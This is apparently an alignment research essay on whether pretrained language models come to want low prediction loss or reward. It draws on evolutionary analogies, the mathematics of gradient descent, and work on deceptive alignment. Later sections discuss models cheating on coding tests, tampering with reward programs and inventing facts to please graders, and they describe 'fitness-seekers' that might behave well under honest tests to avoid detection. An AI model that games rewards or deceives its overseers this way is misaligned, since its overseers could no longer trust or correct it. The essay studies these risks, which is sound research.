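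Turner's argument requires only that evolution selected humans for fitness without making them want it, while Soares and Yudkowsky's argument also requires this outcome to be typical of optimization. If their forecast held for pretraining, it would count against the loss-seeking hypothesis, because a network selected for low loss would end up wanting something else.

### Would anyone accept the trade?

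Soares defends the claim about humans with imagined offers. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of scenery and art with a mechanism that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food, and to adjust your attractiveness so that losing interest in art doesn't lose you any potential partners. A more extreme offer is to kill you and use your atoms to build a being that does nothing but spread your genes as effectively as possible. Most people would find this abhorrent, but a creature that wanted only fitness would think it close to the best offer it could get.

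A reply called *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers* suggests milder offers, such as a pill that makes unhealthy foods taste horrible or one that makes you recognize and enjoy places that are good for your health. It argues that most people would take at least one such pill. They probably would, but people already want to be healthy, so taking one doesn't show that they want fitness. The offer to replace you is a better test because it separates two aims that normally lead to the same choice, as the "Lyon" example does for a language model.

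Refusing the offer shows that a person wants other things besides fitness, but they may still want fitness too. Some people do make their major decisions with the number and prospects of their children in mind. Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that much of premodern history looks like people consciously pursuing something close to fitness, citing the nobility's concern with bloodlines and the command to "be fruitful and multiply". This is good evidence that some people want descendants, but weaker evidence that they want copies of their genes, since a noble family could also pass its name and estate to an adopted heir who carried few or none of those copies.

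Soares presses this point by asking whether parents would stop loving their children if the children moved from DNA to silicon. The pseudonymous writer peralice objects, in *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, that this confuses two meanings of "gene". In natural selection, a gene is a unit of heredity, not a particular molecule. If selection favored copies of the molecule, cells would be full of spare copies of the genome, which an animal could make using almost no resources. In peralice's view, most people want a future with many people like themselves, and this amounts to wanting their genes to spread.

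The distinction is correct, and it weakens the example of the silicon children. But wanting there to be people like oneself still differs from wanting one's traits to become more common than other people's, which is what natural selection favors. A person who wants only the first could be content even if everyone else had just as many children.

### Are humans a success by fitness?

Cannell argues mainly from humans' reproductive success. He estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times better than a typical great ape species, measured by copies of their genes. If intelligence usually led a species to abandon reproduction, he would expect to find traces of other intelligent species that had died out, such as the ruins of cities built by early relatives of elephants. The absence of such traces suggests to him that evolution kept people's desires in line with fitness even as their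 abilities grew.

Critics replied that natural selection favors variants that become more common relative to other variants, even if the whole population shrinks as a result. Sotala gives an example from a biology textbook in which some bushes evolve trunks, shade their neighbors, and take their water and nutrients, so trees replace bushes. But growing trunks takes energy, and once every plant is a tree, they shade one another and all produce less fruit, and so fewer offspring, than the bushes did. Cannell answered that humans aren't a failure by any reasonable measure, so the choice of measure doesn't affect his conclusion.

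Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection* defines natural selection more broadly, as favoring anything that tends to go on existing. By that standard humans may be doing extremely well, because they could one day spread to other galaxies. Readers objected that this replaces competition between individuals with the survival of the group. One added that surviving and spreading would help with almost any goal, so it isn't surprising that people want to do both.

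The survival of the species also doesn't show what its members want. Humans became numerous largely through farming and medicine, which people developed to eat and to keep their families alive. Cannell has a fair answer to the claim that such desires must soon lead to disaster by the standard of fitness. But people who want food and healthy children can have many descendants without wanting fitness, just as a base model can get a low loss without wanting a low loss.

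### Does selection aim at fitness?

Sotala thinks the standard argument misdescribes selection when it assumes that evolution optimized humans for fitness. A breeder who wants moths with light wings might start with 100 moths in which 60% of the copies of a wing-color gene are the light variant. The breeder picks every light moth, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. In the next generation the light variant rises to 67.5%. If each chosen moth contributes 100 egg or sperm cells, the light variant has a fitness of 45 and the dark variant 32.5. The breeder was selecting for lightness, and the fitness numbers measure how strongly. Any variant the breeder favored would have had the higher fitness.

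Sotala argues that the mathematics is the same when birds do the selecting, so natural selection also acts on particular traits. The traits it favors change with conditions. Soot favored dark moths, and cleaner air favored light ones again. Some bacteria produce a toxin and its antidote, which helps them while their neighbors are vulnerable. Once only immune bacteria remain, the toxin wastes energy and selection removes it. Selection later removes the antidote too, and then producing both helps again. *Concepts of fitness and selection* supports part of Sotala's argument. It compares four major definitions of fitness and argues that fitness under each can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection.

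If selection favored particular traits, humans look much less like a failure. Selection gave people several desires, including the desires to have sex, to have children and to look after children, even other people's. Sotala points out that sex alone was never enough, because a baby dies if nobody wants to care for it. Limiting family size is also not new. During one anthropological study of the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, tend to have fewer than farmers, who can put children to work. In a 2022 survey, only 22% of respondents neither had nor wanted children. On this account, people still weigh the same desires, and contraception has only changed how they limit family size.

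Critics thought the comparison with infanticide was misleading, because pregnancy is dangerous and takes a lot of the mother's energy even if the baby dies. They also pointed out that very few men try to become sperm donors, though some donors have hundreds of children. Sotala replied that our ancestors had no sperm banks, so selection had no chance to favor donating. That explains the behavior, but it also supports the critics' point, because men who wanted fitness would try to donate once they understood what a donation does, even though their ancestors never could.

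Another critic accepted Sotala's facts about changing traits but denied that selection favors them at random. Dark wings spread in sooty cities because they helped moths survive and reproduce, and light wings spread later for the same reason. A breeder starts with a preference for light wings and uses it to decide which moths reproduce, whereas in nature the environment determines which moths reproduce and the color follows. Selection can also favor a conditional rule such as "grow long fur if it is cold and short fur if it is warm", so the favored trait can change without a change in what selection favors overall.

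Sotala is right that nothing compares organisms against a separate standard of fitness, and the critic is right that leaving descendants explains why one trait after another spread. Turner's argument still holds, because it could refer to leaving descendants instead of fitness. The CoinRun agent that ignored the coin is a counterexample of the same kind, so the argument doesn't depend on biology alone.

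### From humans to other learners

In the discussion of Turner's essay, Paul Christiano doubted that we can learn much about trained agents from how people learn within a lifetime. The brain learns partly from internal rewards, yet most people don't live only for those rewards. Christiano called the analogy with trained agents "pretty weak evidence", because the brain does a lot besides search for behavior that gets high reward. He didn't think that the details of people's fear of death, or of their desire for their children to succeed, fit the theory that all human desires come from reward learning. Steven Byrnes thought reward had an outsized influence on people's goals but agreed that it wasn't the only influence. As an example of something that isn't learned, he gave the circuitry that regulates heart rate, which he believes genes specify in detail. If genes supply some desires directly,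 humans are a poor guide to an agent shaped only by reward.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu criticize the forecast on other grounds in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), arguing that Soares and Yudkowsky offer an analogy instead of evidence and that their theory makes no predictions that data could refute. Peralice compares the forecast to estimating the casualties of the war in Ukraine from the average for all wars. Such an average may be useful before a war begins, but reports from the war soon outweigh it, and researchers can now study trained AIs directly.

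Sotala came to distinguish a weak version of the evolutionary argument from a strong one. In the weak version, the desires a process produces need not serve its original purpose, so we have no particular reason to expect an AI to keep pursuing the intended goal when its circumstances change. In the strong version, we should expect the AI's behavior to depart from that goal until it is unrecognizable. Sotala accepts only the weak version, as does peralice, in similar terms. The critic who defended the comparison with moths replied that the worry about AI requires only the weak version. That version may be enough to justify concern, but it isn't enough to predict what an AI will want.

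The human case shows that selection for something doesn't always produce a desire for it, but one case doesn't tell us how often it does. It would support a forecast about pretrained predictors only if pretraining resembled natural selection in whatever kept humans from wanting fitness. One likely reason humans didn't come to want fitness is that our ancestors had no concept of it.

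## Where does the comparison with evolution fail for next-token prediction?

One reason people don't want fitness is that our ancestors had no concept of it. That reason doesn't apply to pretraining, because a language model's training text includes many explanations of what a loss is. Natural selection and gradient descent also differ in what they change, how often feedback arrives, how stable the scoring is, and how they find improvements. Some of these differences make loss-seeking more likely than the human case suggests, and others make it less likely.

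### A concept our ancestors lacked

In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope argues that evolution couldn't tune people's rewards directly toward inclusive genetic fitness, because ancestral humans had no concept of it. A gene can change which experiences a brain finds rewarding, and a person then comes to value the things they associate with those experiences. Our ancestors could associate pleasure with honey, sex or a laughing child, but not with the spread of their genes. Biologists only worked out the idea in the 20th century, so selection had no earlier chance to favor brains that would care about it.

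One reply is that our ancestors did have similar concepts, such as the number of their descendants or the power of their family, and some people value these things today. But this fits Pope's argument, because people seem to value these things more than the one their ancestors had no concept of, as the rarity of sperm donors suggests.

Humans have had the concept of inclusive fitness for only a few generations, far too short a time for selection to favor people who act on it. The human case is therefore evidence about learners that have no concept of what training selects for. But a network can acquire the concept of loss partway through pretraining, and gradient descent then continues to change its weights. If acting on that concept improved the network's predictions, pretraining would have time to reinforce it. So we can't rule out loss-seeking just because people don't seek fitness.

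### What selection and gradient descent change

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) describes a generation of animals that go through many billions of steps of learning, all of which is lost when they die. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly outgrow whatever kept its behavior in line.) Differences in how many offspring the animals left slightly change the balance of traits in the next generation. In pretraining, gradient descent changes the weights that produce the predictions, and each change carries over to the next step.

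Steven Byrnes, replying to CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), basically agreed that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, including the brain's architecture and reward function, which then runs during an animal's life. He noted that another school, which includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, considers learning within a lifetime less important, and that Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to that school.

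If Byrnes is right, human desires could drift away from fitness at two steps, because the rewards that genes build into the brain only roughly track fitness, and what a person comes to value only roughly tracks those rewards. Gradient descent doesn't work through genes, so it could directly strengthen a desire for low loss if that desire improved predictions. Selection could only favor genes for a brain that might learn to want fitness. This difference also weakens the evolutionary case against loss-seeking.

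However, changing a network directly is different from choosing its goals. A network doesn't store its goals in a separate place where gradient descent could adjust them, and the derivative for each weight measures only that weight's effect on the output. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), on their book's website, describing evolution and gradient descent as optimizers that "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior." A critic of Pope added that gradient descent leaves a mess that later training doesn't clean up. As possible evidence, the critic noted that a language model easily learns to fill gaps in the middle of a text if trained to do so from the beginning, but has difficulty learning this later. If that is typical, a network that begins by modeling text will probably keep doing so.

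Yudkowsky and Soares think the most important difference is how much information each process can store. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases. Each is one of four letters and so holds two bits, which makes about 750 megabytes in total, much of it repetitive. The 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, over a thousand times as much.

One argument is that natural selection had to find simple solutions because a genome holds little information. Our ancestors needed to look like good friends, and the easiest way for a few genes to do this was to make people who cared about their friends. Gradient descent can instead store a huge number of conversational patterns in a model, so the model can sound friendly without caring about anyone.

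The same reasoning counts against loss-seeking. A single desire to do well might be a compact solution for a small genome, but a large network has room for detailed knowledge of each kind of text. The desire wouldn't save much space anyway, because a loss-seeking predictor still needs to know that Paris is the capital of France.

The two processes also differ in how much step-by-step computation they allow. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with about four sequential operations in each, so it can perform about 500 steps in a row before it has to give its probabilities for the next token. In the discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, 1a3orn argues that a mutation could lead to a brain that uses ten million steps in a row, provided this didn't take much energy. An explicit goal is therefore less useful to a base model in pretraining than to an animal, because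 the animal can spend a whole afternoon working out how to reach the goal and the model can't.

### Feedback on every token

Natural selection accumulates information slowly. If each pair of parents has eight offspring and only two survive to breed, selection keeps one in four, which adds at most about two bits of information per generation. A page of 1,000 tokens gives a network 1,000 separate errors, and gradient descent uses them to calculate a correction for every weight.

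Training and evolution differ enormously in the number of corrections they make, which is a better measure than calendar time. Online commenters have compared calendar time and disagree about how much the difference matters. One compared a training run of about five months with the 50 years it takes a person to have grandchildren, and thought the difference fairly small, especially as AIs read and write much faster than people. Another replied that selection usually needs thousands of years to produce a noticeable new trait in mammals.

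The delay also helps explain human desires. Someone who chooses a partner or shares a meal can't find out for decades whether the choice helped spread their genes, which is too late for the brain to learn from it. Selection instead favored immediate rewards for stand-ins such as sex, which contraception later separated from reproduction. In pretraining, the score for a token arrives at once and depends only on the prediction of that token, so gradient descent doesn't need such stand-ins. The case for Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast that a trained system will end up wanting something odd is therefore weaker for pretraining than for evolution.

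Immediate feedback makes low loss an easier goal to pursue than fitness, because a loss-seeking predictor has to consider only the score of its next output, while an animal seeking fitness would have to plan for its grandchildren. But it also makes such a goal less useful. The network receives detailed corrections on every kind of text, from recipes to court judgments, so its knowledge of each kind improves directly, and a general aim of scoring well adds little.

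### A scoring rule that stays the same

*There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* argues that evolution has no fixed target, because what it favors depends on the evolving animals as well as their environment. The paper's example is the side-blotched lizard, whose males have orange, blue or yellow throats, each color with its own way of finding mates. Aggressive orange males take territory from blue ones, yellow males sneak past orange ones to mate with females, and blue males guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow ones away. Each color does well when the color it beats is common, so the most successful color keeps changing in a cycle.

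Pretraining uses the same loss formula throughout. Developers usually shuffle the documents, so the mixture of texts also stays roughly the same. One network's success at predicting "Paris" doesn't make the word harder for another network to predict.

A general goal is most useful when conditions change. A lizard that understood fitness and wanted it could change how it finds mates whenever the common color changed, while a lizard with a fixed instinct couldn't. In pretraining, the target is fixed, and a habit that improved predictions early on usually still improves them later, so a network gains less than the lizard would from replacing its habits with a general aim.

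Genes can also compete with one another inside an animal. Some produce both a poison that kills sperm cells and an antidote that protects the cells carrying the gene. Such genes can spread even though they reduce the animal's fertility. The weights of a network don't compete this way in pretraining, because gradient descent changes all of them according to their effect on the same loss. No part of the network can gain by making the predictions worse, although a part might resist change if other parts come to depend on it. We should therefore expect training to shape a network more consistently for low loss than evolution shaped animals for reproduction, but this is a claim about the network's performance, not about what it wants.

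### Following the slope

Gradient descent calculates which direction lowers the loss and moves that way, while natural selection only filters variants that arise by chance. But an argument well known among alignment researchers shows that, under certain conditions, selection behaves like gradient descent on average.

Suppose a genome is a list of numbers *x* and has a fitness score f(x). A parent leaves one exact copy of itself and one copy with a small random mutation *δ*, and only one of the two survives to be the next parent. The mutant survives with probability σ(f(x+δ) − f(x)), where σ is a function that rises with the difference in fitness, such as the sigmoid. For a very small mutation, the difference is approximately δ·∇f(x), which is the slope of the fitness function in the direction of the mutation. The expected change in the genome is then

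$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta x] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,\sigma(\delta\cdot\nabla f)\big] \approx \sigma'(0)\,s^2\,\nabla f(x)$$

where s² is the variance of the mutation along each coordinate. The part of σ that doesn't depend on fitness drops out, because a mutation is exactly as likely as its opposite. What remains points up the slope of fitness, just as gradient descent points down the slope of the loss.

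For example, suppose the genome is a single number, fitness rises by 2 for each unit, and each mutation adds or subtracts 0.01. A helpful mutation then survives 50.5% of the time and a harmful one 49.5%. The genome moves up or down by 0.01 in about half of generations, but it climbs by an average of only 0.00005 per generation. It would take about 20,000 generations for the total climb to match the typical random drift. Buckman concludes in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that evolution approaches gradient descent under a few assumptions, and that calculating the gradient directly is a vastly more efficient way to get the same update.

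The argument relies on six conditions, none of which is wholly true in nature.

| Condition | What happens in nature |
|---|---|
| The fitness function stays fixed | The environment and other organisms keep changing it |
| The genome is a fixed number of continuous values | DNA uses four separate letters, and genomes change length |
| Mutations are equally likely in every direction | Some mutations are much more common than others |
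| Mutations are infinitely small | They are small compared with the genome, but finite |
| One parent has two offspring, and one survives | Large populations carry many mutations at once |
| Organisms don't exchange genes | Sex mixes genes, and some microbes pass genes directly to one another |

A second version of the argument replaces the last two conditions with the assumption that genes eventually mix throughout the whole population, so that each mutation either spreads to everyone or disappears. This rules out speciation, the splitting of one species into several.

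A critic objected that a real population wouldn't stay together, because members with slightly different genomes would soon follow different slopes and split into many separate lines (speciation). The critic also noted that gradient descent's randomness comes from the choice of training examples, so changes to two weights can be strongly correlated, while the argument's mutations are uncorrelated. The step sizes differ too. The reply was that the argument indeed doesn't match gradient descent's randomness, but that the differences in randomness and step size are minor details and speciation is irrelevant to the comparison.

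The critic is right that "equivalent" is too strong a word for this result. But speciation matters less here, because developers usually train one network rather than a population. The critic's most important point may be that the result is almost inevitable. If mutations are equally likely in every direction, only the slope of fitness can give the average change a direction, so nearly any process of small random changes and selection would give the same result. The argument therefore supports the general claim that both processes strengthen whatever scores well, but we can't use it to predict what goals a network will have.

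The difference in efficiency still matters for loss-seeking. If wanting fitness gave an organism a slight advantage, that desire could easily be lost to random drift. If wanting low loss gave a model a slight advantage, gradient descent would gradually strengthen the desire. It would also remove a desire that made predictions slightly worse. On ordinary text, however, wanting low loss gives a model no advantage.

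### Breeders and brains

Selective breeding, in which people control the conditions, may be a better comparison. Breeders selected dogs for how they behaved around people, and dogs are now calmer than wolves and respond more strongly to human faces. People who make this comparison think it would be strange to call dogs a failure for not pursuing fitness in every possible environment, and similarly strange to expect a model to pursue reward in every situation when training only taught it to do well in the situations it met. The same reasoning applies to low loss and favors the data-modeling view.

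Breeding also started with wolves, which already had desires that breeders could redirect. A dog might sit to please its breeder because it belongs to a social species, but a network with random weights has no wish to please anyone. For a pretrained network to want a good score, training would have to create that desire from scratch.

Selection can't rule out that a network seeks low loss, because selection limits only the traits that affect the result. A tiger's coat looks bright orange to us, but deer can't easily tell orange from green, so the color hides the tiger well enough. Selection by the eyes of deer therefore put little limit on how the coat would look to people. Similarly, the loss on ordinary text depends on a network's probabilities and puts little limit on whether the network thinks about its score when it calculates them.

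Others think the best comparison is with learning in the brain. On this view, a network's weights correspond to the connections between brain cells, and a training run corresponds to a lifetime of learning. The field of AI research corresponds to evolution, since it chooses the architecture and training method. 1a3orn supports this comparison because ideas about the brain have repeatedly helped researchers design networks, including convolutional networks for images, and 1a3orn knew of no case where ideas about evolution had done so.

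Defenders of the evolutionary comparison listed parallels in the same discussion. Networks can fit their training data too closely, and species can become too specialized for one habitat. A network can lose an old skill when it trains on a new task, much as species lose structures they no longer use. 1a3orn objected that people had found these parallels only after the facts were known, and that even a little knowledge of deep learning is a better guide than an analogy. One reply was that people originally made the comparison only as an example of selecting for something without producing a desire for it.

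The comparison with brains gives some support to the data-modeling view. The brain probably learns partly by predicting what it will sense next and correcting its errors. If this kind of learning usually produced a desire for accurate predictions above all else, we might expect people to sit in dark, silent rooms, where the next moment is easy to predict. They don't, but this is weak evidence because people also have hunger, curiosity and other desires that would get them out of the room.

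Buckman compares gradient descent to evolution instead. On that view, what a model picks up from the text in front of it corresponds to what an animal learns. A base model could then come to aim at low loss while processing one document, much as a person acquires ambitions during a lifetime, and start the next document without that aim.

### Knowing what loss is

A model's knowledge of loss functions might not affect its goals at all. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a language model to someone shut in a box who has to predict conversations between very alien creatures, with trillions of examples to learn from. Doing this well takes intelligence, but the person doesn't need to become like the creatures. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "you don't have to become drunk" to predict what drunk people will say.

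The argument that a model can imitate friendly people without becoming friendly applies equally to wanting low loss. The training text includes papers by engineers who want a lower loss and stories about AIs that want a higher score. A network can learn to predict both kinds of text without sharing either desire. It may need some of a writer's skills. For example, it needs some ability to find good chess moves to predict a good player's moves, but it doesn't need to want to win.

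A similar gap between knowledge and motivation exists for good behavior. A base model could memorize a company's rules for its AI and still write convincing dialogue for an AI character that breaks them. But further training can make a model act on a concept. For example, developers can train an assistant to recognize a distressed user's irrational belief and gently question it.

Developers could probably connect the concept of loss to a model's outputs in a similar way. Suppose they added documents describing faults in the scoring program, such as the one in the "Lyon" example, and the program really did score those documents that way. If the faults were different each time, a network would do best by reading the description and working out which answer would score well. On the affected tokens, a network that gave the scored answer a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of 0.105 nats, compared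 with 4.605 nats for one that continued to model the text and gave that answer 0.01. If one token in 10,000 were affected, the average loss would be 0.00045 nats lower, and gradient descent would tend to strengthen reasoning about the score. Evolution could not have done this with our ancestors, because no change to their environment could have rewarded them for using a concept they didn't have.

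Even that network might only have learned to follow the descriptions, as it would follow any other instructions, without caring about its score. Ordinary pretraining doesn't include such documents. Knowledge of loss functions still helps the network predict machine learning papers and code, and gradient descent strengthens that knowledge for this reason.

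## Is prediction loss a less natural goal than reward?

A language model's training text describes both losses and rewards, so a model could form a goal about either. Gradient descent strengthens a goal only if acting on it improves the score, and aiming at reward can do so in many more situations than aiming at low loss. This gives reward an advantage, even though low loss might seem easier to want. One short formula defines low loss for every document, while reward depends on whichever grader the developers chose.

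### What each signal scores

The reinforcement learning update for a response is the direction that makes the response more likely, multiplied by its reward. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper about training models with random rewards, describes this direction as a sum of one term for each token, and the same reward multiplies every term. If a 500-token answer with one mistaken sentence earns a reward of 1, the update makes the mistaken sentence more likely along with the rest. Apart from a scaling factor, a reward of 1 produces the same update that pretraining would make if the response were a document in the corpus.

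The difference is that the model wrote this document itself. It draws each response *y* to a prompt *x* with its own probability π_θ(y | x). These probabilities always add up to 1, so the updates cancel out on average when every response earns the same reward:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Only differences in reward can push the model in a consistent direction. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two answers, A and B, which earn rewards r_A and r_B. The slope of the average reward with respect to the log-odds of A is 0.25 × (r_A − r_B). If the grader gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, training makes A more likely. If the grader gives both answers 1, training has no average effect, even if A is true and B is false. A model can therefore predict what training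 will strengthen from the grader's preferences, but may not be able to do so just from which answer is true.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes two automatic graders that were equally accurate overall but didn't check facts. One gave higher scores to confident details, and models trained on it learned to invent details about things that don't exist. The other gave higher scores to signs of diligence, and models trained on it learned to avoid answering factual questions.

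In pretraining, the documents determine which continuations training makes more likely. If a document continues with A, the update raises the probability of A, whatever the model would have written. To predict what will score well, a model has to predict how the text continues, which a predictor that models the data does anyway.

Reward can also depend on a much longer stretch of behavior than prediction loss does. A coding agent may take hundreds of actions before a grader scores the result, and an early action, such as installing a tool or changing the file that contains the tests, can raise the reward much later. An agent that wants reward therefore has reasons to plan and to gain control over its surroundings, while a predictor that wants low loss has no such reasons during pretraining, because its outputs can't change the document.

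### How much room each signal leaves

*Using predictors in corrigible systems*, an entry in a contest on designing AI that lets people correct it and shut it down, argues that prediction loss leaves a model little room for far-reaching goals because every context in the training data has its own standard of accuracy. A predictor that tried to bring about some distant outcome would have to distort its probabilities in some contexts, which would raise its loss there.

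Suppose a predictor believes that the next word is "tea" with probability 0.7 but reports 0.75, because more text about tea would serve some other goal. Its expected loss rises by about 0.0064 nats each time it does this, and gradient descent pushes against the distortion at every such position. Reporting 0.71 would add only about 0.0002 nats, far less than the errors real networks make anyway. Training therefore constrains the predictor's reports tightly, but it wouldn't remove a very slight bias quickly.

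Reward gives much less detailed feedback than prediction loss. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information about a whole response. If a model's loss averages 3 nats per token, a 500-token document gives it about 1,500 nats, or nearly 2,200 bits, of information it couldn't predict. Many strategies can also earn the same reward. If the reward is a niceness score plus a correctness score, a response that scores 0.6 on both earns 1.2, and so does one that scores 0.9 for niceness and 0.3 for correctness.

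*Using predictors in corrigible systems* suggests that this is how training on human feedback damaged GPT-4's calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The reward presumably didn't measure calibration, so calibration could get worse without lowering the reward.

This is a good argument against expecting pretraining to produce a model that wants paperclips or power. But it isn't evidence against a desire for low loss, because a predictor with that desire satisfies the constraint perfectly. An ideal predictor that deliberately maximized its accuracy on the next token would have no reason to behave differently from one that didn't, since it would care about nothing beyond that token. Of the goals a base model might have, accuracy on the next token is the kind that pretraining constrains least, and it is one of the least dangerous.

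The argument assumes an ideal predictor, and *Using predictors in corrigible systems* lists several ways a real one could fall short. The most important is the self-confirming prediction, described earlier, where the loss doesn't determine which answer the model gives. Training on text the model generates could also create gaps, because some of that text may resemble nothing else in the data. Finally, a network might develop an internal search with some other goal. That goal would matter only if it changed the outputs somewhere, and the loss would then suppress it unless the network could already hide it. A network probably couldn't hide a half-formed goal, so it would be difficult for one to develop gradually.

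### Is low loss a simple goal to store?

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues give the main argument that low loss is a natural goal. They measure a goal's complexity by how much information a network would need to specify it if the network already had a good model of the world, which any network with low loss needs. Knowledge of grammar, chemistry, people and everything else required to predict text well belongs to that model. The goal adds only an instruction to minimize cross-entropy, which they say "should be almost trivial to encode".

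The goal "satisfy human preferences" would take more information, because the network would have to store what people want, or at least enough to pick out "human preferences" from everything else it knows. A goal such as making paperclips is much simpler. A model with that goal could work out during training that it should please its overseers for now, without storing anything about their preferences as part of its goal.

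Differences in the complexity of goals could matter a lot if training favors simple networks. If each extra bit halves the chance that training finds a particular solution, a goal that takes 10 more bits to specify than maximizing paperclips would be about 1,000 times less likely. The goal of low loss doesn't have this disadvantage, so deceptive alignment gains little from having a simpler goal.

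Deception could also develop because of the order in which a network learns. It might learn rough substitutes for the intended goal, then come to understand its training before those substitutes became accurate. Pretending to share the intended goal would then be a good strategy. But this requires the intended goal to be difficult to learn. Because the prediction goal is simple, a network would be more likely to learn it before becoming capable of deception.

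Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues qualify the argument by noting that a model can't simply minimize cross-entropy, because it also needs information about which data stream it is predicting. They call this the model's "camera". How developers collected the data is just another fact about the world, but it is hard to extend that fact to new situations, such as a future in which nobody collects or selects text. Many extensions fit the training data equally well, so the model needs further information to settle on one.

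The simplest solution may be to consider every possible data stream, including simulated ones, as the general inductor does. Ruling out simulated streams takes more information. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues worry that deception could be a simple way to avoid needing that information, because a deceptive model could work out which interpretation of its data would bring it the most power and use that one. But a deceptive model also has to specify a camera, because it needs some way to tell how well its real goal is being met in any possible world. They conclude that the likelihood of deception depends mainly on which camera is simpler, and they suggest that developers collect data as straightforwardly as possible.

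The argument compares prediction goals with unrelated goals such as making paperclips. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues group the loss-minimizing agent with the other honest predictors, so the argument doesn't make loss-seeking more likely than data modeling. It also does little to distinguish a goal of low loss from a goal of high reward. A model that already understands graders could store "do what the grader will reward" in very little space and work out the details for each task. Low loss may be slightly simpler to store than reward, but simplicity does little to favor a goal if acting on it never changes the score.

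### Why Turner now thinks reward-seeking is likelier

In 2025, Turner revised part of the argument that reward isn't what trained agents aim at. By then, language models often cheated on programming tasks, for example by writing code that returned the expected test results without solving the problem. Some readers took this "reward hacking" as evidence that Turner was wrong.

Turner replied that the term covers two behaviors. In *specification gaming*, a model finds an unintended way to produce output that earns a high reward, such as writing the test answers directly into its code. In *reward optimization*, a model tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that calculates it. The 2022 essay was about reward optimization, and Turner considers nearly all the observed cheating to be specification gaming.

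Turner does accept having made a mistake, however. Turner reasoned in the essay that training strengthens the thoughts an agent already has, and that an agent knows nothing about reward early in training, so it would develop other motives first. That could be true of the kind of agent Turner had in mind, a robot that starts from nothing. But a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning.

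Turner gives two other reasons why he considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. Pretraining may teach a model the stereotype that clever AIs try to get reward, and a model that believes it is a clever AI may then try to get reward too. Giving language models chosen priorities has also proved easier than Turner expected, so developers could probably make a model prioritize reward by telling it to or by training it on examples.

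Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer spontaneously. For the prediction to fail, a trained model would have to choose getting more reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward more than 70% of the time, in varied contexts. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, and developers must not have instructed or trained it to want reward. Turner also predicts that if such a model did appear, the stereotype would be responsible. A reward optimizer that had never read about AI could be evidence against this.

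A model that worked out what the grader would accept and gave exactly that, without interfering with the grader, probably wouldn't meet these strict conditions, although it would be a reward-seeker by Mallen and Shlegeris's definition. Turner also counts a model as optimizing reward if it chooses actions because they maximize reward, even without tampering, but thinks researchers don't yet have a reliable test for this. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might only be using "reward" loosely for success, repeating what it has read about AI, or pursuing reward as a means to something else.

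Some readers thought the distinction mattered less than Turner did. One argued that recent models seem to want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what graders reward than what people intend, and that this could become dangerous for much the same reasons as wanting the reward signal itself. Another pointed out that there is usually no reward signal to overwrite after training, so the two kinds of model would rarely behave differently. Both points are reasonable, but the distinction still matters when a model can reach the scoring system, because only a reward optimizer has a reason to tamper with that system when it could do the task instead.

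Turner's reasons for revising the argument don't apply well to pretraining. Reinforcement learning starts with a network that already knows what reward is, but a network in pretraining learns to model text before it learns what a loss is. The stereotype affects a model through its idea of what kind of AI it is, but a base model predicts every kind of writer and has no particular character.

### Other goals close to reward

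In *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research, January 2026), Alex Mallen, who co-developed the behavioral selection model, argues that people who expect reward-seekers should also expect models with several similar goals. Mallen calls all of these models fitness-seekers. They want training to select them, or want something that leads almost directly to selection. Such goals apply in every context and don't require a model to reason from a more distant goal.

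The difference between two of these goals depends on how reinforcement learning credits individual actions. Many methods strengthen each action in proportion to its *return*, the sum of the rewards that come after it, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose an agent takes three actions and receives rewards of 1, 0 and 2, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The return on the first action is 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62, and the return on the third is 2. An agent that wants a high total for the episode might use its third action to go back and raise the first reward. An agent that cares only about the return on its current action has no reason to, because that return doesn't include earlier rewards.

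| Kind of fitness-seeker | What it wants | How it might behave differently | Closest counterpart in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | High reward for the current episode | Takes control of its reward even if developers then replace it | A predictor that wants low total loss on the current document |
| Return-on-the-action seeker | High return on the current action | Doesn't help other actions unless this raises its own return | A predictor that wants low loss on the next token |
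| Deployment influence seeker | To be the model that does the work after training | Gives up reward if this helps it stay in use | A predictor that gives low-loss output so that training leaves it unchanged |

These goals pose different risks. Developers could run what Mallen calls an honest test, offering a model full control of its training in an isolated environment. If the model believed the offer, a reward-on-the-episode seeker would maximize its reward and reveal itself. A deployment influence seeker would behave well, because misbehaving could prevent its release. Mallen therefore warns that training away obvious reward-seekers might leave models that are harder to notice.

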